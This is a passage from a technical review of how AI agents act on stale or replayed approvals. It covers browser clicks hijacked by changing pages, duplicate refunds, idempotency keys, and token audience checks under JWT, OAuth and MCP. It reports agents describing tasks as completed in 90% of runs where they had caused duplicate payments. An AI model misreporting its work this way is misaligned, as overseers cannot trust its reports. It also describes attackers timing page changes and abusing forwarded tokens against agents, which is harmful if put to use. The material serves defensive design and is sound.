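Browser agents have a similar gap within a single step. The agent captures the page, a language model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the agent then clicks, even if the page has changed. On the Forbes home page, Jiang and colleagues saw an advertisement load over the spot an agent was about to click, so the click opened the advertisement. Desktop agents have the same problem. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

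Jiang and colleagues sort the changes into three types. The layout can change, as when a pop-up covers a button. The data can change while the layout stays the same, as when a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has found it to be under the user's $600 limit. Or something can expire, such as a one-time password. The researchers built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, added five cases on real sites including eBay, Amazon and Yahoo Finance, and tested ten openly available agents on all 14.

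Every agent failed at least nine cases, and seven failed all 14. The other three avoided the layout errors because they address page elements by stable identifiers, whereas most of the seven click at screen coordinates. A click at a coordinate hits whatever is at that point. If an element addressed by its identifier disappears, the action usually fails, which is much safer than hitting something else. Midscene, an agent that reads the structure of the page but clicks by position, failed every case, which shows that how an agent acts on the page matters more than how it reads it.

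Stable identifiers did not help when the data changed. The "buy" button is still the same element after the price rises from $500 to $700, and all ten agents failed every case of this type.

These results show that the agents do not notice changes, but they do not measure how often changes cause harm, because the test pages were designed to change while the agent was thinking. Some of the cases are also mild. On Yahoo Finance, the agent reported a share price that was a few seconds out of date, and an expired password mostly means the agent has to try again.

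As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues have the browser record changes while the agent plans. One standard browser function reports elements, text and attributes that change, and another reports elements that change size. Just before acting, the software checks the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and none of the errors occurred in ten runs of each case. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, presumably because the agent still acted on an old observation.

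The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. It also left about 0.13 seconds between looking at the record and clicking, because browsers offer no way to do both at once. Suppose an attacker knows that planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and schedules one change to land in a remaining gap of w seconds. The best chance of success is

w / (b − a)

With w = 0.13 and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the simple model gives a success rate of 2.6%. The rate was lower in trials, with 2 successes in 1,000 when the change always came at 13 seconds and 3 in 1,000 when it came at random between 10 and 15 seconds. Real planning times do not follow the simple model, so neither the calculated rate nor the trial rates apply directly to another agent.

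False alarms are likely to be the larger practical problem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement or a turning carousel, can stop the agent unnecessarily. They measured blocked errors and added delay, but not how often the check interrupts ordinary work. On a page with a carousel that turns every few seconds, it could interrupt nearly every step. The record also covers only what happens in the browser, so it misses a price increase on the shop's server if the page doesn't refresh.

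They suggest that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant parts of the page, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. This would close the remaining gap for changes on the page. For a price stored on the server, the shop's server needs to check the same kind of condition.

### Pinning the thing as well as its name

For files, the most direct remedy is to include a digest of the content in the approved request, next to the path. The command runner then reads the file, computes its digest and refuses to run the command if the two digests differ. The repaired Claude Code similarly checks a downloaded plugin against its approved digest.

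Content digests also detect changes only in the files they cover. A script can call other scripts, and a familiar command can trigger a project's own automation, as it did in Wang's experiment. Unlicensed effects occurred in 45% of the 20 runs (95% confidence interval 26–66%), and the token did not significantly reduce that rate (p = 1). Pinning every file that a command might touch would help, but developers often cannot list those files in advance.

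A command runner that computes a file's digest and then reopens the file by name recreates the old Unix race. The long-standing solution in operating systems is to open the file once and use the resulting handle for everything that follows. The handle stays attached to the file itself, so changing a symbolic link afterward doesn't affect which file the runner uses. Santos-Grueiro notes that Claude Code's documentation describes a related precaution, a second check of where a path leads when the program opens the file.

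A handle fixes which file the program uses but not what the file contains, because another program may still write to it. A runner can guard against this by copying the content to a place nobody else can write to, computing the digest of the copy and running the copy. A handle also belongs to a running program on one machine, so it can protect the last few milliseconds before a command runs, but a queue cannot hold it for the 20 minutes between the supervisor's click and the refund.

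For database records, a version number can serve the same purpose as a digest. If the order record is at version 7 when the supervisor approves the change, the approval names version 7. The service makes the change only if the record is still at that version, checking and writing in one atomic step. This works only if version numbers keep rising. If somebody restored a backup and the numbering restarted from an earlier point, a different record could carry the number 7. Santos-Grueiro's proofs assume this never happens.

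Version checks can be too strict, as his tests with LangChain show. Five models worked on support tickets, and each put two changes to one ticket into a single message. Both changes were approved at version 7, but the first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched. LangChain on its own applied both changes every time, while the ticket service with a version check always refused the second. That refusal is welcome if both changes are refunds for the same lamp, but if one is a refund and the other a note to the customer, the supervisor has to click again.

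His policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the model had never read also caused refusals, three or four for each model. A version number that covers less of the ticket causes fewer of these refusals. In another of his tests, a check that used counters covering a whole service blocked nine harmless cases. All nine went through when the check covered only the facts that mattered to the action.

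For the refund, the approval service can resolve "original card" to a specific card before the supervisor sees the request, show her the last four digits, and replace the phrase in the request with that card's identifier. The system's designers must also decide which parts of the order to pin. The payment service should refuse if the price, the card or the refund status has changed since 10:00, but it need not refuse if a colleague has only corrected the spelling of the delivery address.

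## Valid proofs used more than once

Pinning the refund status prevents a second payment only if the payment service updates the order in the same step as it pays. Often it cannot, because the money moves through an outside provider and the order record is updated later. Until then, a second copy of the supervisor's proof passes every check described so far, because the digest matches, the order record has not changed and the signature is genuine.

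Checking the signature cannot reveal the second use because the check uses only the proof and the signer's public key, so it gives the same result at 10:20 and at 10:21. Tying the proof to a key that only the worker holds would stop a thief with a copy, but not a worker that sends the request twice. The payment service can detect the repeat only if it keeps a record of what it has already paid.

### Keeping a record of spent proofs

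An expiry time limits how long a proof works, but not how many times it can be used. If the approval service issues proofs that last 30 minutes, a proof issued at 10:00 can authorize one refund or fifty before it expires at 10:30.

The issuer gives each proof a one-time identifier to limit the number of uses. *JSON Web Token (JWT) RFC7519*, the specification of a common format for signed tokens, defines a "jti" field that can serve this purpose. Issuers must choose its values so that two proofs are extremely unlikely to get the same one by accident. The field prevents reuse only if the payment service stores the identifier when it accepts a proof and refuses any later proof that carries it.

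The service can eventually delete the identifier, but deleting it at the expiry time is too early. Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly, so many services accept a token slightly after it expires. OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in through another service, permits a "small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes", according to *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a ticket on the standard's issue tracker. If a proof expires at time t and the service allows a leeway of s, it has to keep the identifier until at least

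t + s

With a leeway of two minutes, the refund's proof works until 10:32. If the service deletes the identifier at 10:30, it treats a copy that arrives at 10:31 as new, and the customer receives another $40. If several servers share the record, the developers also have to extend the time the identifier is kept by the largest difference between the servers' clocks, because a server with a slow clock accepts the proof for longer.

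After that, the expiry check refuses every remaining copy, so the record stays small. At ten refunds a second, it holds 19,200 identifiers for a 32-minute period. Losing the record is a bigger problem than storing it. If the service restarts with an empty record or restores an old backup, it has to refuse all proofs issued before the loss, because the record no longer shows which ones have been paid.

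### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose one worker stalls at 10:20, a second worker takes over its job, and both send the proof. The payment service handles the two requests in parallel, so the old Unix race can recur. For each request, the service looks up the identifier, finds nothing and pays $40. It writes the identifier to the record only after making both payments.

The service can close this gap by combining the lookup and the write. It inserts the identifier into a database table that permits each value only once. If two requests submit the same identifier, the database accepts one and rejects the other, and only the accepted request may pay.

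A crash between the insertion and the payment can still leave the two inconsistent. If the service inserts first and crashes before it pays, the proof is marked as used but the customer receives nothing. If it pays first and crashes before it inserts, the proof still looks unused after the restart. The service avoids both outcomes only if the insertion and the payment commit as one atomic step. It can do this for store credit held in its own database, but not for a card payment, because its database transaction can't include the card provider. *PACE* (2026) describes an executor for resources that the system controls. The executor marks a one-use token as used only after rechecking the approved request and the current state, and it holds a lease on every resource involved until the action is complete.

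Faults of this kind are hard to find by reading a protocol one message at a time. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four protocols through which agents pay for goods and services, and uses a theorem prover to search for sequences of events that violate 18 security properties. One property is that a credential or one-time value causes at most one payment or service. Many of the violations found across all 18 properties appeared only when retries, parallel sessions or reusable credentials were combined. The models are based on the written specifications, and deployed products may contain extra checks.

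### Replay, semantic replay and honest retries

A record of spent proofs handles only one of the ways in which a second request for the same refund can arise.

| Case | What reaches the payment service | What a record of spent proofs does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The same proof again | Refuses it | The service refuses |
| Semantic replay | A new proof for a refund it has already paid | Accepts it, because the identifier is new | The service refuses, because the supervisor approved one refund |
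| Honest retry | The same request, from a worker that never received the reply | Refuses it, and the worker still does not know whether the customer has the money | The service returns the result of the first attempt |

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "semantic replay" for issuing, admitting or carrying out an authorisation more often than it permits, even though each token works only once. In the paper's example, a user confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, an issuer that tracks only tokens creates a second one, and a second $500 transfer goes through.

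Agents often request an action again when they can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded. Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times each, for 10,152 runs in total. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a handover or restart. These figures count requests, not payments. A simulated issuer that tracked only identifiers granted a new token for all 4,036 requests, but the researchers designed it to do so, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is among real issuers.

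An agent can also repeat a request after being restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. An agent restored from a 10:15 checkpoint has no memory of the refund at 10:20. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the amount and recipient match an earlier call, the agent receives the recorded response and the tool does not run again. If they differ, the system blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. The comparison needs no rules for individual tools, but it makes the decision to pay depend on a model's judgement. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes the evidence for ACRFence as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues. This is enough evidence to take the failure seriously, but too little to justify relying on the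 defence.

### Counting decisions instead of tokens

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps a lasting record of each decision and treats tokens as mere references to it. An authorisation has three parts:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ identifies the action through its user, operation, arguments and target, e is the confirmation event, such as the supervisor's click, and b is the number of times the action may run. The database permits only one record for each pair of σ and e. For the refund, b is 1, and the record passes through three steps:

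1. Issue. The approval service creates the record. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record back, with no additional uses.
2. Prepare. Just before the call, the executor checks that the authorisation is still valid and changes its state from "issued" to "prepared" in one atomic step. If two workers try this together, one succeeds. The step also produces a fixed key, computed from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the name of the tool.
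3. Commit. The executor sends the call with that key. The tool returns a receipt containing the same key, and CapLease checks the receipt before it marks the use as committed.

If the worker crashes after Prepare, its replacement finds the prepared record and sends the call again with the same key.

The record must include the confirmation event because two identical refunds can both be legitimate. A customer with two faulty lamps on one order may be owed two $40 refunds, so the supervisor clicks twice. But if the supervisor's browser sends a single click twice, the approval service must register only one event. CapLease assumes that it does, and would otherwise authorise both payments.

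In tests on each of the 282 actions, CapLease allowed no extra execution when a fresh request was made, when eight workers competed for one authorisation, or when the process crashed. It also passed 12,000 trials in which the researchers killed and restarted the process at one of twelve points. SUDP, an earlier design that ties each single-use grant to an exact operation, stopped every reuse of the same grant but issued a new grant whenever the agent asked again. An ordinary server database with the same records and transitions performed exactly as well as CapLease. A company that already has a central approval database therefore needs only a record for each decision and atomic changes to that record, not a new token format.

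These results depend on two conditions. First, CapLease has to recognise when differently written calls mean the same thing. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. Second, the sink has to honour the key. Duplicates returned in a test with a sink that ignored the key, because CapLease could limit how often it admitted a call but not how often the sink acted on it.

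### When the payment succeeds and the reply is lost

At 10:20 the payment provider sends $40 to the customer, but its reply never reaches the worker. If the worker resubmits the refund as a new request, the customer receives $80 in total.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from paying twice. An operation is idempotent if running it repeatedly has the same effect as running it once. The key is a label that the worker chooses, attaches to the first request and saves. The provider stores the key with the result. When a retry arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result without paying again. The payment company Stripe returns an error if a key is reused with different parameters, so a retry whose amount has changed to $400 also fails.

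An agent that checks whether the refund went through before trying again can still issue it twice. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services with twelve kinds of fault. When a service had acted but its reply got lost, six frontier models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. The same models caused duplicates in 56% of cases when the request was still on its way, because they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first one took effect.

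More careful checking does not solve this, as Li proves. Suppose an agent always completes the task within a time T of the timeout when its first request has vanished for good. To do so, it must send another request within T. Now suppose the first request has not vanished but takes effect after a delay of δ, and that new records take up to λ to become visible. If

δ > T + λ

then everything the agent can see before it resends is the same in both situations. It therefore resends in both, and in the second one the action happens twice.

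Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of cases. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of cases, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. Having software attach the keys gave the right result in 94% of cases, and the average task took a minute and a half.

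Originally, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Li then let every service accept them and reran four of the models.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates when every service accepts keys |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted and the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
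| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from how the agents handled the keys. Among retries of requests still in transit, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused one. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. Because the services are simulated and the mix of faults is artificial, these percentages do not predict how often a real agent pays twice. The difference between old and new keys, however, follows from how keys work.

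The way a tool describes its keys can also affect which one a model uses. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the tool labelled an additional key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time. It is safer for the worker's software to create one key per approved refund and overwrite any key the model supplies.

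How the software creates the key matters too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the software recomputes the key on every attempt and the blocks last an hour, a refund sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 has two different keys. A retry by a replacement agent with a new identity would also have a different key. Two legitimate refunds of $40 within the hour would share a key, so the customer with two faulty lamps would be paid for only one. A key derived from the supervisor's confirmation, as in CapLease, avoids these problems.

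Ordinary client libraries can repeat an action by retrying a request before the model is involved. When Li added a common type of client library that automatically resends requests after a timeout, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. People are unlikely to learn about a duplicate from the agent's report, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

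### Keys that the provider forgets

Providers do not keep idempotency keys forever. Resend, an email-sending service for software, keeps them for 24 hours, according to its documentation. Suppose a refund provider does the same, and the worker stops on Friday evening after the provider has paid a refund but before the worker receives the reply. When somebody restarts the worker on Monday, it retries with the correct key, but the provider has deleted its record of that key and pays the refund again.

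A forgotten key is more dangerous than an identifier forgotten from the record of spent proofs. An expired proof fails the expiry check even if its identifier has been forgotten, but a key has no expiry date for the provider to check. The supervisor's proof expired on Friday, so a worker that checked it again on Monday would stop. The outside provider never receives the proof, so it can't make that check.

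Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, turns this into a rule for payment software that processes a continuous stream of orders. The provider has to remember a key for longer than H, the longest possible time between the first processing of an order and its repetition:

H = c + p + d + r + m(d + r) + L

The software saves its progress at intervals of c, with a minimum pause of p between saves. An outage lasts d and the restart takes r. Orders pile up during both, and working through them takes m(d + r). L allows for orders that arrive late. In one example with a 45-minute outage, H is about an hour and a half, well within a 24-hour retention period, but an outage lasting a whole weekend would exceed that period.

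Each number is easy to find, but they are recorded in different places, such as configuration files, the operators' notes and the provider's documentation, so reviewers seldom compare them. Sharma ran 16 scenarios on real message-queue software with a simulated provider. The predicted fault appeared in all of them, and no second charge occurred in a control where the provider retained its keys indefinitely. Routine testing is likely to miss such faults. In 630 pipelines generated for the study, simulating five-minute outages would have found 15% of these faults, and finding all of them required 12-hour outages.

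### Replacing a refund that may still arrive

The worker cannot simply repeat the old request if the provider no longer has a record of the key or never supported keys. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four ways of recovering a refund after an interruption. They ran 42 scripted histories for each method, with providers that recognise repeated keys, providers that only answer queries about past requests, and providers that do neither.

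Resending with a new key handled 30 of the 42 histories correctly. Checking first that the agent still had permission raised this to 36, but in the other six, the agent had permission and the retry paid twice. Reusing the old key handled 31 correctly. The rest failed because some providers ignored or had forgotten the key, and some retries went out after the agent had lost permission. A permission check therefore can't replace reusing the key, or vice versa.

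Only one policy handled all 42 cases correctly. It looked up the earlier request and never sent another, completing 21 refunds, refusing 15 and leaving six unresolved. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the provider and the scoring rules, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the policy follows those rules. The six unresolved refunds are a drawback, because some of those customers may be waiting for money that nobody has sent.

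A worker might instead declare the refund failed and request a replacement with a new key. If the original was only delayed, the provider receives two requests with different keys. Each key prevents only repeats of its own request, and nothing links the two requests, so the provider treats them as separate refunds and pays both.

AID-Guard (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reserves one use for each approved effect and keeps the reservation until the outcome is certain. Before a request leaves, it passes three checkpoints, H1 to H3. At H1, AID-Guard ties the proposal it has evaluated to a single transaction, so the same evaluation cannot lead to two refunds. At H2, it consumes the supervisor's confirmation, reserves the one permitted use and issues a single token. At H3, the program that holds the payment credentials claims the token, and the reservation changes to "in flight" in the same atomic step.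 The later checkpoints recheck facts that may have changed since the earlier ones.

If the reply goes missing, the reservation remains in flight, and AID-Guard queries the provider instead of issuing a replacement. If the provider reports a payment, AID-Guard records it and takes no further action. To send a replacement, AID-Guard first needs proof that the original request has had no effect and a guarantee that it never will. Tong and colleagues call this guarantee a delivery fence. In the refund example, the provider cancels the original request and agrees to reject it if it arrives later. AID-Guard can then either release the reservation or pass it to exactly one successor, which may use a new key because the old request can no longer trigger a payment.

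The fence needs four things from the provider:

- a stable identity for the original request
- a way to cancel it that also blocks late delivery
- a reliable answer on whether it was paid or cancelled
- a memory of that answer for the whole recovery period

Cancelling the retry on the worker's side isn't enough, because the first request may already have left.

Tong and colleagues tested the design against Stripe's test mode, where no real money moves. Their main series had 210 trials in seven groups of 30, including valid payments, repeated requests, repeated keys with changed contents and attempts to bypass authentication. All 210 ended as predicted. Stripe's records contained exactly one payment object for each trial that should have created one, and none for the attempted bypasses.

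They tested the successor rule in 40 schedules, 30 with Stripe and ten with Resend. On Stripe, they cancelled a payment, checked that Stripe rejected a late attempt to confirm it, and then sent one successor. On Resend, they cancelled a scheduled email and sent one replacement. No duplicates occurred. In ten more schedules, the local software crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard had recorded the fence. After restarting, AID-Guard did not send a successor until it had looked up the cancellation at Stripe.

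Tong and colleagues ran a further 30 trials in which they sent a confirmation and a cancellation to Stripe at the same moment. The cancellation won every time and nobody was charged. The trials therefore did not test the more dangerous order, in which the confirmation narrowly wins and AID-Guard has to detect the payment and withhold the successor. Tong and colleagues point to their separate trials of successful payments and lost replies, but none of those included a simultaneous cancellation. If the trials are independent, 30 wins out of 30 are still compatible with the confirmation winning almost one race in ten.

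The recovery and race trials also tested mainly whether the providers behave as AID-Guard needs them to. AID-Guard's own transfer of the reservation ran in separate experiments. When the researchers removed its single-use rule or its recovery fence from one of those experiments, no additional effects occurred, because the provider's own protections caught the repeats. They caution that this does not make either control unnecessary. However, these tests cannot show how much the two controls add when the provider already has good protections.

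AID-Guard can recover less when the provider offers less support. Resend keeps keys for only 24 hours, so the fence lasts no longer than that. If a provider has no reliable cancellation or lookup, AID-Guard marks the refund as uncertain, keeps the reservation and permits neither a retry nor a successor. In its strictest setting it also blocks many legitimate actions, but this refusal is deliberate. Any automatic answer would be a guess, so somebody has to ask the provider whether the customer received the $40.

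## Proofs presented to the wrong endpoint

Asking the provider about a missing $40 helps only if the worker sent the refund to the right provider. Suppose the company runs a test copy of its payment service at `pay-test.example`, which moves imaginary money so that developers can try out changes, and a live copy at `pay.example`, which moves real money. A developer tests the lamp refund with a copied order record, and the supervisor approves it on a screen marked "test". But somebody has copied the worker's settings from the live system, so the worker sends the request and the proof to `pay.example`, and a real customer receives $40.

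This payment passes the checks described so far. The digest covers six fields, none of which identifies the service. The copied order record has the same version number as the original. The proof's one-time identifier is not in the live service's record of spent proofs, because each copy of the service keeps its own record. If one approval service signs for both copies, the signature is also valid.

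Mistakes like this have several causes. A service may not check the proof's audience, or the issuer may have defined the audience so broadly that it includes both services. A gateway between the two parties may forward the caller's proof to a service the caller never chose. A tool's name may also later point to a different server from the one the user approved.

### Approvals that worked on another machine

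Both wrong-machine cases among the advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected came from approvals that were not tied to a machine. OpenClaw can control several computers, called nodes, through one central gateway. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an operator's approval of a command for one node could also be used on another node under the same gateway. The approval request did not have to include the node's identifier, so OpenClaw could not check which node the approval was for. Since version 2026.2.23, it requires the identifier, stores it with the approval, and refuses to run the command on any other node.

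The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity. One operator controls all the machines involved, but they can still differ a great deal, so a command that clears a folder of test data on a laptop may clear customer records on a server.

In the other case, a standing permission for a file transfer on one node also allowed it on another, until version 2026.8.1 tied the permission to its node. OpenClaw's documentation page *File transfers* describes what appears to be part of the same repair, although it does not mention the advisory. Older permissions stay inactive until the operator reviews them. The operator can delete each one, keep it as a deliberate wildcard, or require a new approval. A new approval records the exact node, the command, the requested path and the location it leads to.

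OpenClaw requires a person to make these decisions because the old permissions are ambiguous. A script can list the permissions that need review but cannot decide what happens to them. The interruption is annoying for anyone who relies on automatic transfers, but converting the old permissions automatically would have required guessing which machines the user meant.

### Naming the intended service

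The JSON Web Token specification provides an audience field, "aud", which holds one or more names. A service must reject the token if its own name is not there. In the refund example, the approval service writes `pay-test.example` in this field, so the live service, `pay.example`, rejects the token and does not pay the refund.

However, the specification makes the audience field optional, so a service that checks the field only when it is present will accept a token without one. The audience name also has to be specific enough to identify a single service. If the test and live copies of the payment service both use the name "payments", the live copy will accept a proof meant for the test copy. The store-credit service might also use that name, and it would then issue $40 of credit on a proof meant for the card refund.

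With many tokens, the issuer does not know where the client intends to use them. This is common in OAuth, a family of standards through which programs obtain tokens to act for users. RFC 8707, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, lets the client tell the issuer, in three steps:

1. The client puts the address of the intended service in a field called "resource" when it requests a token.
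2. The authorisation server, which issues the tokens, restricts the token's audience to that service. It may use the address itself or translate it into a more general name.
3. The service compares the audience with its own name.

The standard calls this field a resource indicator. It ties a token to a destination, but does not cover the operation, the order or the amount. It also depends on the authorisation server, which may ignore the field. Zuplo, a company that sells gateway software, says the identity provider may then name itself or the organisation's general API as the audience, instead of the tool server. A tool server that checks the audience properly will refuse every such token. That is safe, but a developer under deadline pressure may add the general API to the accepted audiences, and the tool server will then accept a token for any service behind that API.

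### MCP's rules on audiences and forwarded tokens

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires MCP servers that use its authorisation scheme to perform the audience check, confirming that each token was issued specifically for them. These rules come from version 2026-07-28, which WorkOS (2026), a seller of login software, described as current in September 2026. A client must include the resource indicator in both its authorisation and token requests, even if the authorisation server does not support it. The client may send an MCP server only tokens from that server's own authorisation server, and the MCP server "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens".

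The ban on transit concerns token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the caller's token to another service, such as a file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the tool server to obtain a separate token for the other service, since tying each token to one resource prevents its misuse across services. It warns that an attacker can gain unauthorised access to a server, or otherwise compromise it, if the server accepts tokens issued for other resources.

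Forwarding a token causes trouble even without an attacker. The file store's rate limits and monitoring may depend on whom the token was issued for. Its logs may also attribute a request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

The developers of an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, found this problem in their own software. Their design decision record, *ADR-005*, describes a critical vulnerability in which the server passed tokens intended for itself directly to Nextcloud. By default, the token now names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. Operators can instead have the server exchange the caller's token for one made for Nextcloud.

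*ADR-005* treats both token exchange and a token with two audiences as compliant with MCP, but token exchange fits the 2026 rules better because they require a separate token for the upstream service. A token with two audiences works at both the MCP server and Nextcloud, so anyone who steals it from the MCP server can use it directly at Nextcloud, where it will pass the audience check.

A proof can also go to the wrong place before any tool server is involved. An MCP client may deal with several authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one may try to make the client send it a code or token issued by another. To prevent this, the client records the chosen server's name before sending the user there, then compares it with the name in the reply. The names must match character for character, so even a trailing slash makes a difference. For now, authorisation servers are only advised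 to include their name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client goes ahead without the comparison. A future version of the specification is expected to make the name compulsory.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as turning lessons from audience confusion into firm requirements. The requirement for resource indicators is older. WorkOS dates it to June 2025 and reports that developers still widely omit both the indicator and the server's audience check. WorkOS has an interest in saying so, but anyone connecting an agent to a tool server should still test whether the server refuses a token issued for another service.

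Many MCP connections also fall outside these rules. Authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate with the client through a program's standard input and output, as local tools often do, should take their credentials from the environment instead.

Even at the right server, a token can permit many actions. It contains scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:write". If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that adds this scope to those it requested before, so a client that began with permission to read can gain permission to write during a long session.

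### Tying each request to a key and an address

An audience check does not stop someone who steals a bearer token from using it at the service for which it was issued. DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", addresses this. The IETF published it as RFC 9449 in 2023. The worker creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the worker signs a small additional proof that contains:

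- the HTTP method, such as POST, which is the usual method for submitting data
- the address of the request, without the query string that may follow it
- the time and a one-time identifier
- a digest of the access token

The payment service checks that the key matches the token and that the method and address match the request. Someone who copies only the token cannot sign a new proof, and someone who also copies a proof cannot use them at another address if the service there checks that the address matches.

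DPoP does not cover the request body, the query string or most headers. The refund's amount is in the body, so a gateway that can read the request could change $40 to $400 without invalidating the DPoP proof. The digest of the approved refund would still reveal the change.

A DPoP proof's omission of the request body is more serious for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because tool calls can share one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. A proof for a POST to `mcp.example.com/mcp` fits a call that reads a file or one that deletes it. The proof's one-time identifier prevents reuse but does not show which tool the client meant to call. MCP's rules use bearer tokens and do not include DPoP among the standards they build on.

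### Signing chosen parts of a request

RFC 9421, which the IETF published in 2024, can cover more of the request. The signer chooses the parts to protect, and the software writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result. For the refund, the text to be signed could begin like this, with the digest shortened:

`"@method": POST`
`"@target-uri": pay.example/refunds`
`"content-digest": sha-256=:…:`

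In practice, the address would be written in full, including the protocol. The last line of the signed text lists the covered parts and can add the time, an expiry and the identity of the key. The signed text includes a digest of the body instead of the body itself. Developers can also include the header that holds the supervisor's proof, which ties that proof to this request.

As well as verifying the signature, the payment service must check that the list includes every part it relies on, because a signature that covers only the method can be valid without authenticating the destination. As with the approval digest, the service must also compute the body's digest itself.

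The body digest covers the exact bytes the worker sent, whereas the approval digest covers the refund in canonical form. If a gateway changes the spacing in the JSON, the approval digest still matches because the refund is the same, but the body digest no longer does.

Both digests are useful because they cover different stages. The worker's signature shows what the worker sent. If the worker changed the amount to $400 before signing, the signature would still be valid, and only checking the payment against the supervisor's approval would stop it.

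### Which check stops the test refund

The refund meant for the test service can reach the live one in two ways. The worker's settings may contain the live address, as in the original example. Or the worker may use the correct test address, but a faulty rule in the company's gateway sends the request to the live service. The table shows what the live service does when it relies on each check.

| Check at the live service | Worker uses the live address | Gateway redirects a request for the test address |
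|---|---|---|
| Signature, expiry and one-time identifier | Pays | Pays |
| Digest of the six approved fields | Pays | Pays |
| Audience of "payments" | Pays | Pays |
| Audience of `pay-test.example` | Refuses | Refuses |
| Address signed by the worker, with DPoP or RFC 9421 | Pays, because the worker signed the live address | Refuses, if the service compares the address with its own fixed name |

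The specific audience works on both routes because the approval service wrote it at the time of approval, when it had the information that the supervisor was looking at the test system. The worker signs an address later, with only the information in its settings. Adding the service's name to the canonical request would work just as well as an audience field, if the payment service compares that name with its own. The company should also give the test and live approval services separate signing keys, so that the live service would reject the test proof even if a developer had misconfigured the audience.

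### When a proxy changes the address

In many systems, the service cannot simply compare the signed address with the address where it receives the request. The worker sends the refund to `pay.example/refunds` over an encrypted connection. A proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on, decrypts the request and forwards it unencrypted to an internal machine at `10.0.0.12:8080/v2/refunds`. This changes the protocol, host, port and path, so if the payment service compared the signed address with the internal one, it would reject every legitimate refund.

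A common solution is for the proxy to put the original address in a header so that the service can reconstruct it. A caller could write that header too, so the proxy has to remove any copy that arrives from outside. Even a correct header does not help with the gateway's faulty rule, because the header and the signature both contain the address the worker sent the request to, not the address where it arrived. The worker signed `pay-test.example` and the header gives the same address, so the live service finds a match and pays.

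The live service should therefore take its public name from its own configuration and compare the signed address with that. Developers need to set the name separately for each copy of the service and include the path if the copies share a host. Suppose the test service is at `pay.example/test` and the live one is at `pay.example/live`, and the proxy removes `/test` or `/live` before forwarding. If both services identify themselves only as `pay.example`, the comparison cannot distinguish them. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to give the most specific address they can, including a path when one is needed to identify a single server.

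Small differences in how addresses are spelled also cause refusals. Under MCP, server addresses should be in lower case with no trailing slash, but software should accept capital letters in the host name. Converting addresses to one agreed form and then requiring an exact match is safer than comparing only their beginnings, because `pay.example.net` also begins with `pay.example`.

Under RFC 9421, the proxy can instead check the worker's signature against the public address, then add its own signature for the internal request. But the payment service then has to trust the proxy's check, and a proxy with a faulty routing rule will still sign the misdirected refund.

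### A different server behind the same name

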